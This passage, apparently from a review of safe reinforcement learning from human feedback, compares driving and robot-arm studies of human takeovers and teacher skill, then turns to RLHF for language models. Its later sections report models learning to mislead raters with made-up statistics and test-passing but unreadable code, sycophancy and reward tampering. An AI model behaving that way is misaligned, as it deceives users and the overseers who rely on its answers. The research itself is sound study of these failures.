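6. In the real arena, the agent imagines 128 possible futures, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first half of it and plans again.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring safely, while judging the clips by sketching took 10 hours, about 6% of the human time. The contractors could explore safely because almost anyone can walk around an arena without falling off. Rahtz and colleagues point out that only a few experts can explore safely in some tasks, such as flying a helicopter. Non-experts could still judge the clips for such a task, but experts would have to supply the recordings.

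An agent trained conventionally on the true reward fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes contractors made while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues say they didn't try very hard to prevent these mistakes, and suggest paying contractors to be more careful. They also trained a version without any of the recordings that contained accidents. The finished agent was about as safe as before, so it had not needed the contractors' accidents to learn to behave safely.

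The finished agent rarely fell off, but it collected two apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected three. An agent that moved at random collected one and fell off in about half of its attempts. In this arena, safer training produced a less capable agent.

The trade-off disappeared in a second arena, where the reward reached the agent through a pair of blocks and increased with the distance between them. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, received the highest possible reward and mostly ignored the apples. The contractors had marked contact with the blocks as bad, and ReQueST was the only method that could do the task.

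The type of feedback mattered a great deal. When contractors labelled moments only as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent ate barely one apple, about as many as it would have by moving at random. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. A sketch gives information throughout the clip, because the curve rises as the agent gets closer to an apple. Contractors had instructions to draw it that way, and to make it negative near an edge or a block. The engineers also added a programmed bonus for eating an apple, since the sketches alone would have taught the agent to stand next to one. The designers had already decided what counted as progress, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

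ReQueST also assumes that people recognise danger when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues consider this reasonable for current tasks, but expect that future systems might tamper with their rewards in ways nobody notices. Some accidents also give no warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it opens its gripper, so people have no nearly unsafe situation to mark down. The designers could instead record people dropping plastic cups.

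### Giving a reason with each preference

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) also train agents in a learned simulator but change how people teach them. In their method, DROPJ, a user first drives a racing car in the learned simulator for a few minutes, occasionally crashing it on purpose. This driving replaces the slow computer search for informative clips. The user then compares pairs of clips and gives a reason for each choice.

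The basic version asks whether each clip is safe, and asks for a preference only if both are. The answers become a target for the reward model, such as:

| Answer | Target probability that clip 1 is better |
|---|---|
| Clip 1 is safe and clip 2 is not | 1 |
| Both are safe and clip 1 is better | 0.75 |
| Both are unsafe, or equally good | 0.5 |

Under the logistic formula, a target of 0.75 trains the reward model to score the two clips about 1.1 points apart. With a target of 1, a larger gap always fits better, so training keeps pushing the unsafe clip's score down. Ordinary comparisons give little information about how much worse a scald is than a spill. Here the designers supply part of that information, and the user only has to say that a clip is unsafe.

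In the basic version, two unsafe clips count as equal, even if one car touches the grass and the other hits a vehicle. A more detailed version lets the user name the most serious problem, so collisions can count more than potholes, and potholes more than grass.

In experiments with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that safety reasons could make the deployed car significantly safer, or make it prioritize the hazards the user cared about. Sometimes this also made the car slower or less safe in another way. They also offer a proof that reward models trained this way put safety first. The proof shows that labels with a safety reason have more influence on the reward model wherever the model is uncertain, but it doesn't guarantee that the car won't crash. The simulator also has to learn what a crash looks like, so the recordings must include past failures or staged ones, such as a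 vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier.

### Taking the wheel

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) presents a method called HACO, in which a person sits at a steering wheel and watches the agent drive in a simulator full of traffic, cones and warning triangles. To take over, the person presses a paddle next to the wheel and drives until the danger has passed. This both prevents an accident and shows the agent what to do.

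HACO has no programmed reward. Like the later system of Peng, Mo and colleagues, it teaches the agent to value the person's action above its own wherever the person took over. Where the person left the agent alone, the agent tries out varied actions. It also pays a cost at the start of each takeover, which depends on the angle θ between its action and the person's:

cost = 1 − cos θ.

An action here is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. If the agent steers left and accelerates while the person steers equally hard to the right and brakes, the two actions are opposite and the cost is 2. If both do the same thing, the cost is 0. Basing the cost on how much the actions disagree allows for slow human reactions. A person who sees the car drifting may grab the wheel half a second later, when the agent has already begun to correct itself, and a fixed cost would penalize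 that correction. The agent learned not to move at all when the cost was fixed, and when there was no cost it drove straight at the edge of the road because it had learned that somebody would take over.

The main results come from three training sessions, each with one person:

| | Training steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
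| Ordinary agent with the best test results | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.73 | 82% |
| Person driving | – | – | 0.16 | 98% |

A session took about 50 minutes, and the person was driving for 27% of the steps. The HACO agent had fewer collisions in training than the ordinary agent by a factor of about 90, mostly because it finished training sooner. Per 1,000 steps, the HACO agent had one collision and the ordinary agent had 2.8. These rates probably understate how much the person reduced collisions, since the ordinary agent's average includes a long period when it could already drive.

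After training, with no person to take over, the HACO agent collided slightly more often than the ordinary agent and about five times as often as a human driver. Two older takeover methods also had few collisions in training (38 and 77), but their agents then averaged 2.4 and 3.4 collisions per test drive.

The agents also picked up the supervisors' habits. People usually rescue a car by braking, so the agents drove slowly and yielded too often at junctions. In a single session, the person intervened less often but for longer, and the trained agent completed 40% of its test drives instead of 83%. When a person takes over may therefore matter as much as how well they drive.

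### How much the supervisor's own driving limits safety

Proxy Value Propagation, the later system by Peng, Mo and colleagues, sets the value of the person's action at 1 and the value of the agent's rejected action at −1. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, extended it so that the agent learns a range of likely values for each action, which helps it deal with uncertainty. They tested both versions in the same simulator as HACO, with human supervisors, for 50,000 steps. The ordinary agent below uses the same underlying algorithm as the extended version, but trained alone for a million steps:

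| | Steps driven by the person | Collisions in training | Collisions per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Value Propagation | 31% | 34 | 0.65 | 80% |
| Extended version | 30% | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |
| Ordinary agent | – | 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |
| Person driving | 100% | 23 | 0.39 | 97% |

The extended version was far safer than the ordinary agent during training, and its final policy was also safer. Its agent had fewer collisions per drive than the person, but it also completed fewer drives, and a car has less time to collide with anything if it leaves the road early.

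The bottom row also shows how far supervision can go. Someone driving the whole time had 23 collisions in 50,000 steps, so a supervised agent with 32 was already close to what its supervisor could achieve alone. In their 2021 driving study, Peng and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for guardians that are programs. Their guardian lets an action through only if it would choose that action itself with a probability density of at least η. The expected number of failures in training, with later ones counting less, is then at most

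ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)),

where ε is the chance per step that the guardian's own action is unsafe, γ is the discount factor, and K measures how wide a range of actions the guardian permits. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.1 and K = 1, this comes to 11,000ε. A guardian that errs once in a million steps guarantees at most 0.011 expected failures, while one that errs once in 10,000 guarantees only 1.1. A stricter guardian lowers the limit but leaves the agent less freedom to learn.

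Collisions in training fell almost to zero when Peng and colleagues used a well-trained network as guardian, and rose when they used weaker networks. This result may not extend to weaker human drivers, since people also differ in how quickly they notice danger. In the one trial with a human guardian, the agent reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, compared with 185,000 for an ordinary agent designed for safety.

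### Showing the supervisor what comes next

A person supervising a learning agent has to guess what it is about to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show the supervisor a row of dots forecasting where the agent's car will be over the next second if it continues with its current action, with red dots warning of a crash.

The agent also learns more from each takeover. Suppose the person brakes because the dots lead into a cone. Older methods record that braking was better at that moment. Predictive Preference Learning assumes that braking would also have been better at each of the next few predicted positions, which are closer to the cone. The agent can therefore learn about dangerous positions without visiting them.

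The assumption becomes less reliable further ahead. Two metres from the cone, the right action may be to swerve. Cai and colleagues prove that the finished agent falls short of its supervisor by an amount that grows with

√(training error + label error) + coverage error.

Label error is the difference between the assumed corrections and what the person would have done. Coverage error is the difference between the positions in the data and those the agent visits. Looking further ahead reduces coverage error but increases label error. In the driving task, looking four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best.

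Cai and colleagues tested the methods both with people and with a trained network in the supervisor's place:

| | People: steps driven | People: test success | Network: steps driven | Network: test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 63% | 11% | 26% | 36% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 49% | 46% | 25% | 56% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 29% | 76% | 20% | 80% |

All figures are for 10,000 training steps, except those for Predictive Preference Learning with the network, which took 6,000. HACO reached 83% in its original study, but with 30,000 steps.

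Forecasts helped whether the supervisor was a person or a network, but the result with people is more important. Every method looked easier to teach when the network supervised. With HACO, people had to drive more than twice as much as the network, and their agents succeeded less than a third as often. Yet the network was the worse driver, completing 83% of its own drives against 95% for the people. It probably taught better because it consistently took over whenever the forecast showed a crash, a departure from the road or very slow driving, whereas people hesitate, react late and differ in what worries them. A study that uses only a network as the "human" may therefore underestimate the work required of real supervisors. The tests of Predictive Preference Learning on robot arms, which wiped a table and fitted a metal ring over a peg, have this limitation.

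The participants were five students with driving licences and video game experience, who practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row. They may have known nothing about machine learning, but they were skilled at both the task and the controls. Cai and colleagues report totals for human effort and test performance but not for collisions in training, so it is unclear how many accidents the forecasts prevented.

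Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where a missed takeover hurts no one. Li, Wang and colleagues also trained a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. A driver supervised it for 100,000 steps over two to three hours. At first the vehicle moved almost at random and the driver took over constantly. Takeovers became rarer, rose again at around 50,000 steps when the researchers introduced busier situations, and then fell. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its route alone, and it later completed a second route it had not trained on. The researchers report how often the driver took over but give no count of collisions or near misses.

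## Experiments comparing skilled and unskilled teachers

Most of the people who supervised those driving agents could already drive, and many had practised on the simulator, so the results can't show how much worse the agents would have done with less skilled teachers. Finding out requires testing the same algorithm with teachers of differing skill, or measuring how good each teacher's corrections are. Wu and colleagues, who claim that their method has no special requirements for teachers, compared two groups of ten people in a driving simulator.

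### An agent that decides when to copy its teacher

The simulated car has to overtake other vehicles on a two-lane road, avoid pedestrians and reach a finishing line. The agent controls only the steering. A programmed reward penalises it for coming close to the edge of the road or the vehicle ahead, for jerky steering and for crashing. A person takes over by turning the wheel more than five degrees, and the agent regains control once the wheel has been still for 0.2 seconds.

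The agent learns from this reward and also copies the person's steering when it looks better than its own, with this weight:

weight = λᵏ × (max[exp(Q_person − Q_agent), 1] − 1).

Q_person is the total future reward that the agent's value network predicts after the person's action, and Q_agent is its prediction for the action the agent would have chosen. The bracketed term is 0.65 when Q_person is higher by half a point and 6.4 when it is higher by two points. In the factor λᵏ, k is the number of the current attempt and λ is slightly below 1. With λ = 0.99, the weight given to the same advantage falls by 63% over 100 attempts.

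This rule affects only what the agent copies. The car still goes where the person steers it, and the value network learns from what happens next. Wu and colleagues argue that this helps even when the steering is poor, because an agent exploring alone tries only small variations on what it already does. The rule is weakest at the start of training, when λᵏ is largest but the value network has been trained on too little driving to evaluate anyone's steering well.

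Wu and colleagues also tested what happens without the filter. In five traffic scenes that the agents had not trained on, the agent with the filter completed every test drive, an ordinary agent with no teacher completed 84.6%, and an agent that copied people with a fixed weight completed only 65.3%. The people it copied all had driving licences and had practised on the simulator, but Wu and colleagues suggest that undesirable human actions disrupted its learning.

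### Practised and unpractised drivers

For the comparison of teachers, every participant watched the agent throughout its training and steered whenever they thought it necessary. These are the average rewards, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | Ten practised teachers | Ten unpractised teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole of training | −0.21 (0.14) | −0.48 (0.17) |
| Parts with human steering | −0.03 (0.41) | −0.46 (0.42) |
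| Parts without it | −0.26 (0.18) | −0.49 (0.18) |

Wu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.11 for the top row, call the difference non-significant and conclude that the method doesn't require proficient teachers. But the difference is large. Dividing it by the typical spread within a group gives

(−0.21 + 0.48) / √((0.14² + 0.17²)/2) = 0.27 / 0.156 ≈ 1.7.

Researchers often call a standardised difference of 0.8 large. If rewards in both groups follow a bell curve, a difference of 1.7 puts the average practised teacher ahead of about 96% of unpractised ones.

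Even if correct, a p-value of 0.11 would not show that practice makes no difference. It means that if practice made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 11% of the time. Small studies often give such values when a real difference exists. To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers have to specify how small a gap would be unimportant, then show that the true gap is unlikely to be larger. The averages and standard deviations in the top row give a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly 0.12 to 0.42, which excludes zero.

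A gap of 1.7 standard deviations between two groups of ten would normally give a p-value of about 0.001, so the reported 0.11 is surprisingly high. The preprint's supplement shows that this is because Wu and colleagues ranked 30 training runs together, including ten with no teacher. The gaps they report imply average ranks of 24.4 for practised teachers, 16.6 for unpractised teachers and 5.5 for no teacher, where 30 is the best run. The ten runs without a teacher are not evidence about whether practice matters, but they increase the overall spread of ranks, which raises the p-value for the gap between the other two groups. When those two groups are compared directly, the practised teacher's agent did better in 89 of the 100 possible pairings, and a rank test gives a p-value of about 0.002. The later journal version repeats both the figure of 0.11 and the conclusion.

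The ranks do support the weaker claim that unpractised teachers, including five who couldn't legally drive, were much better than no teacher. The ten runs without a teacher had an average rank of 5.5, the lowest possible for ten runs out of 30, so every run with a teacher earned more reward than every run without one. The unpractised teachers were still clearly worse than the practised ones.

It is less clear whether the difference came from skill at the controls, knowledge of how the agent learns or skill at driving, because the practised teachers had an advantage in all three. They had spent an hour learning to use the simulator. They had also trained agents in an earlier experiment, so they may have learned when it helps to step in. All ten had driving licences, compared with five of the unpractised group.

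Wu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of a driving licence by comparing the five unpractised teachers who had one with the five who didn't, and found no significant difference. With groups of five, a standard t-test detects a difference only if the observed gap is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, so a licence could have a large effect without the test detecting it.

Average reward during training depends on both how quickly an agent learns and how well it drives in the end, and Wu and colleagues didn't compare the two groups' finished agents in test drives. They also didn't report collisions by group, so the lower reward of agents with unpractised teachers could reflect more crashes, jerky steering or driving too close to the kerb.

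### Two operators and one robot

A robot arm is harder to control than a car's steering wheel. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) started from the observation that even experts handle some moments badly. They recorded people hanging a decorative knot on a hook. Everyone picked up the knot in much the same way, but their movements varied widely in the stages that needed precision.

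Their method uses this inconsistency to decide how closely the robot should follow people. For each situation s, a network learns the average human action and its standard deviation σ(s). The robot then has to satisfy

distance from the average human action ≤ κ × σ(s),

where κ is a constant. Suppose operators always grasp the coffee cup by its handle but dither when they set it down on a crowded table. The robot must copy the grasp closely, but it can work out for itself how to put the cup down.

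A second network enforces the limit by setting a number λ(s) for each situation. It raises λ when the robot strays too far from the human average and lowers it when the robot is within the limit. The robot's training objective weights predicted reward by 1/(1 + λ) and imitation by λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, imitation gets three-quarters of the weight, and with λ = 0 the robot is trained on predicted reward alone. The robot receives 10 points for completing the task and −0.05 for every other step. A classifier detects success, and the operator corrects its mistakes with a foot pedal.

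To test the effect of skill, Zhao and colleagues had two people train a robot to push a T-shaped block into place. One knew the controls and when to intervene, and completed the task in 99 steps on average. The other tended to make mistakes while intervening and needed 125 steps. Between 50 and 60 minutes into training, the robot's success rate averaged about 74% across the two operators. A competing method that only imitated corrections averaged 63% at 60 minutes, with a lower confidence bound of 40%.

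The result is promising, but it comes from two people and one training run with each. The difference in success between the methods could be luck, and a confidence bound from two runs means little. Even a large gap between the operators would not show that skill caused it, since two people also differ in patience and in how they prefer to push a block.

The engineers had also supplied some of the expertise that an unskilled operator would lack. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every small mistake makes a robot dependent on help, so they wrote a standard procedure for when to intervene.

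Consistency is also an imperfect sign of quality. An operator who always grips the cup badly, by its rim, has a small σ, so the method makes the robot copy the grip closely. The programmed reward discourages this grip, but λ rises whenever the robot departs from it. Wu and colleagues' rule handles this case better if the value network rates the grip as bad, because the robot then stops copying it. Neither rule detects a bad habit that the reward doesn't penalise.

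### How good practised operators' corrections are

In studies of takeovers, "skilled" usually means that a person has used the controls before. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of such people's corrections. Eight participants with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The researchers had already trained a strong policy for each task, and used its value estimates to compare the person's action at each moment with the one the robot would have taken.

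The human action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. HACO and Proxy Value Propagation, the takeover methods for driving, train an agent to value the person's action above its own at every takeover. With these participants, that ranking would have been wrong between 30% and 48% of the time. If each correction were a comparison with random errors, the theory's rule for noisy labels would require about 6 times as many corrections from the best participant as from a perfect teacher, and about 770 times as many from the worst. The real multiples are probably much lower, since many of the wrong choices may have been between actions of nearly equal value.

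Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated how many steps the robot would need to reach its goal after each human action, compared with the best action available. The average ratio was 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it had started. Some of these apparent mistakes may be differences in strategy. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the reference policy grasps it from the right, and moving the arm round would then count as moving away from the goal under the policy's estimate.

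Takeovers are difficult partly because they start wherever the robot got stuck. *ROVE* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which operators wearing motion-capture equipment take control of a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Even highly skilled operators hesitate at first, pull the hand back or spend time matching their posture to the robot's. Skill at the task or with the controls does little to prevent this.

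The robot in *ROVE* had to wipe a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. When it imitated the operators' interventions, it did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on earlier demonstrations, and it often copied their hesitation. *ROVE* instead learns to estimate progress and trains the robot to favour actions that lead to better progress than usual. It splits each intervention into an initial adjustment and the recovery that follows, and places a large penalty at the end of the adjustment so that the operator's fumbling doesn't count as part of a good recovery. Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task.

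### Treating a correction as a suggestion

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose that a robot should treat a person's corrections as suggestions of where to explore. Their method adds a small bonus to the reward for each step the person controls. The robot then tries similar actions and learns whether they work from the task's own reward, which is given only for success.

A simple bonus for each takeover would teach the coffee robot to get stuck so that someone would rescue it. Suppose the robot jams its cup against the sofa and a person takes over. Reinforcement learning gives credit to the steps that lead to a reward, so a bonus of 0.5 for the takeover would add almost 0.5 to the estimated value of jamming the cup.

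The method therefore keeps two estimates of how good each action is:

1. The task estimate learns from the programmed reward alone.
2. The optimistic estimate adds the bonus on steps where a person is in control. For everything that happens afterwards, it uses the task estimate, which contains no bonus.
3. The robot chooses actions that the optimistic estimate rates highly, and also imitates people's corrections to a small degree.
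4. As the robot improves, people take over less often, so fewer of the steps it learns from carry a bonus.

The robot now gains nothing by jamming the cup, because it was in control at that moment and the value of what follows comes from the task estimate. In simulation, performance stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but a version with a single estimate performed worse as the bonus grew.

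Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and the bonus method did best on both. On a pair of real robot arms, Teegavarapu and colleagues compared it with a method that combined imitation with reward but had no bonus. The bonus method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, while the other method never did. It also poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70% of ten attempts, compared with 30% for the other method. People had to control the arms for 18.1% of the training steps on the first task and 10.7% on the second, compared with 25.2% and 23.8% for the other method. These experiments show that an algorithm can tolerate imperfect corrections, but they don't compare operators of different skill.

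### Takeovers at inconsistent moments

Operators also differ in when they step in, and even the same operator's timing may vary. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at various tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. The less consistent operator's timing varied by more than 3.3 seconds in 13% of cases.

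A teacher's reaction time matters for methods that treat a takeover as a sign that the robot has just done something wrong. Zhang and colleagues subtract one point from the robot's reward on the step before each takeover. If a person reacts three seconds late, this penalizes a movement that didn't prompt the takeover, and next time it may penalize a different one. An ordinary value network averages these penalties into a single number.

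The method learns the range of likely outcomes for each action. The robot considers several actions, ignores the best outcomes of each and picks the action whose remaining outcomes have the highest average. Suppose a fast swing of the arm earns 10 points for a success eight times out of ten and −1 for a takeover the other two times, while a slower movement always earns 7. The fast swing has the higher average, 7.8, but ignoring the best 30% of outcomes lowers it to about 6.9, so the robot chooses the slower movement.

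The robot also had a programmed reward of 10 points for success. On the task of arranging boxes, it reached a success rate of 94%, well ahead of four other methods. In these simulations, people decided only when to intervene, and trained policies supplied the corrections. This design separates timing from skill at the controls, and the results show that a robot can cope with erratic timing when the corrections are good. In two further tasks with real robots, people both decided when to intervene and supplied the corrections, and the robots reached success rates above 90% within 35 to 60 minutes.

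Teegavarapu and colleagues found that participants took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, and rarely reacted to a single bad action. A model based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than one based on bad actions, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened. Much of the timing remains hard to predict, even when practised operators are the ones taking over.

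### Demonstrations, ratings and instructions

Teachers' skill has also varied in studies where they don't take control from the agent. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability*, Taylor, Suay and Chernova (2011) collected demonstrations of simulated robot soccer from three people with different levels of skill at the game. Their method, human-agent transfer, summarises the demonstrations as rules, uses the rules as a starting policy and then improves that policy with the game's own reward. These agents learned faster and played better than agents without demonstrations, and the best result came from combining the best demonstrations of two teachers. The demonstrations only need to give the agent a useful starting point, because it can later abandon whatever doesn't earn reward. As with the two robot operators, three people are too few to measure how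 much skill matters.

*GUIDE* examined more general cognitive abilities. Fifty people rated an agent that also received a sparse programmed reward, and a program learned to reproduce each person's ratings so that training could continue without them. People who did better on a set of cognitive tests tended to train better agents, which suggests that a teacher without technical training can still have useful abilities. However, this is a correlation, and people who do well on such tests may also have more experience with computer games. A program that copies a person's ratings will also copy their systematic errors, so a weak teacher's errors may keep affecting the agent after the teacher leaves.

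In *InterPReT* (2026), people who knew little about machine learning taught an agent to drive in a racing game by demonstrating and by giving instructions in words, which the system used to reorganise the agent's policy. They could watch the agent, examine how it made decisions and choose when to stop training. Their agents were more robust than those that laypeople trained with a standard imitation method. There was no programmed reward to correct for the teachers' mistakes, so this is some of the best evidence that a better interface can make up for missing technical knowledge. However, the study compares two teaching methods and doesn't show how an expert would have done with either.

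### Copying people and learning from reward

Poor teaching generally harms agents that only imitate more than agents that also learn from reward. In the most direct comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested each trained robot 15 times on four tasks, first under the training conditions and then with someone moving the object during the attempt. HIL-SERL, the established method in the middle row, adds people's actions to the robot's stored experience but learns from reward without explicitly imitating those actions.

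| Success, undisturbed → disturbed | Close a bin | Push a block | Hang a knot | Pick up a spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 93% → 7% | 53% → 27% | 53% → 27% | 87% → 27% |
| Reward without explicit imitation (HIL-SERL) | 93% → 33% | 27% → 20% | 0% → 0% | 47% → 27% |
| Zhao and colleagues' combination | 100% → 93% | 67% → 47% | 100% → 53% | 87% → 80% |

The robot trained by imitation closed the bin almost every time when the bin stayed still, but almost never when it moved. It had learned what people did in familiar positions, and had no reward from which to learn what else would work. However, HIL-SERL did worse than imitation on three of the four undisturbed tasks, because the robot had a large space to explore and rarely succeeded while exploring it. When Zhao and colleagues removed imitation from their own method, the robot learned to close the bin roughly as well but took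 about 13 minutes longer. When they removed the reward, its success rate dropped sharply.

Imitation can be the better choice when the teacher is reliable. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, where trained policies supplied the corrections, a method that relies heavily on imitation matched theirs on the two easier tasks but fell far behind on the two harder ones.

Nearly all the agents in these studies that coped best with imperfect teachers had a programmed reward, even if it only signaled success. That reward let them discover that a correction was bad, so the tolerance that Wu, Zhao and Teegavarapu and their colleagues found may not carry over to strict RLHF. In a comparable RLHF experiment, researchers would need to have experts and novices compare clips of a task while hiding its true reward from the agent.

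The studies of driving and robot takeovers also provide very little evidence about harm. Wu and colleagues penalised crashes but didn't count them for each group of teachers. Zhao and colleagues restricted the robot's movements for safety and reported success, speed and human effort. Only Zhang and colleagues counted safety violations, defined in their simulations as leaving the permitted workspace, moving too fast or hitting the robot's own body. Choosing actions by their worse outcomes prevented an average of 28 violations per training run in the box task, and the finished policy had none. Another version of the method had fewer violations during training but succeeded much less often, because the robot became too cautious to finish the task. Trained policies carried out every correction in those simulations, so the counts don't measure how many accidents a clumsy human operator would have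 caused.

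## Language models: raters who cannot easily check the answer

Language models produce long answers, proofs and programs, which can be wrong in ways that an attentive reader won't notice. Anyone can see whether a robot spills a cup of coffee, but a rater checking a proof has to follow every step, and one checking a program has to think of the inputs on which it might fail. Recognising a good result can take nearly as much skill as producing one, whereas the original argument for RLHF was that people could recognise good behaviour even if they couldn't demonstrate it.

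### How a missed error becomes the goal

Suppose users ask a model for a program that counts the days between two dates. At first, half of its programs are correct. Another 30% are neat and readable but ignore leap years, and the other 20% crash. Raters test each program on two simple pairs of dates with no 29 February between them, so the correct programs and the neat ones both pass. Training would then go like this:

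1. One rater in five thinks of leap years and always picks the correct program over the neat one. The others see two working programs and pick the neat one 70% of the time. The neat program therefore wins 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of these comparisons.
2. The reward model fits the logistic formula with β = 1, so it scores the neat program ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 points above the correct one. Programs that crash lose almost every comparison and score far lower.
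3. Training reweights the programs by exp(reward/λ), as in the theory section. With λ = 0.1, the neat program's share grows elevenfold relative to the correct program's, and the crashes almost disappear.
4. The trained model ignores leap years 87% of the time and writes a correct program 13% of the time.

If each rater now judges whether one program works, approval is 83%, up from 74%, because four in five raters miss the leap-year bug. Correctness has fallen from 50% to 13%. More labels would not help, because the error is systematic, like the hidden spill in the theory section.

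Slightly more skilled raters would reverse the result. If two in five thought of leap years, the neat program would win 42% of comparisons, and the same training would cut the share of programs with the bug to about 2%. The result reverses when more than about 29% of raters think of leap years. That threshold rises to 44% if the raters who miss the bug pick the neat program 90% of the time, so raters need more skill when wrong answers are more attractive.

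### Answers that persuade

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provided early evidence that raters reward appealing answers even when they contain mistakes. The study varied how assertive and complex a model's answers were. Raters preferred the assertive answers, and their overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. The study also found preliminary signs that RLHF made models more assertive.

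In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) then measured how training affects the people who judge the results. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test (34 on average).

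The raters had relevant skills. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. Raters earned more for correct judgments. For each task, they judged the models' answers to 250 questions, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which.

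The researchers trained the reading model with two different rewards. The general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers to their own questions. The task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. The programming run therefore used a simulated teacher, with human judges.

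| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, raters chose wrongly between two options 58.5% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they weren't making less effort. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed all the tests the raters thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained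 models on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

Later work has cast serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward models never saw the passages. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, and for 86–88% of the questions that part didn't contain enough information to answer them. On those questions, the model could learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original set-up, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

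They then used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only the reading task with the general reward, and they didn't repeat the tests with human raters. They also found that the programming set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

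Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. The team argues that many companies also shorten inputs, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long articles. The second point fairly describes some raters. But in the original experiment the model answering the questions lacked the information too, and a company training a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document. As of 2026, the study is good evidence that RLHF can teach a model to persuade raters when it cannot succeed honestly, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the model could learn to be right. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that the incentive to mislead is real and that it has affected deployed products trained on users'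 feedback (the best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025).

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, but in a simulated marketplace the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Agreeable answers and correct ones

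A rater may reward a wrong answer, even one whose error isn't subtle, because it agrees with what the user already believes. Researchers call models' tendency to agree with users sycophancy, and a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues linked it to human ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) summarises the study as finding that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

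Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a preference turns into a more sycophantic model. Take a question that contains a false belief, and pair every answer that agrees with it with every answer that corrects it. For each pair, P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The bias is then

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)).

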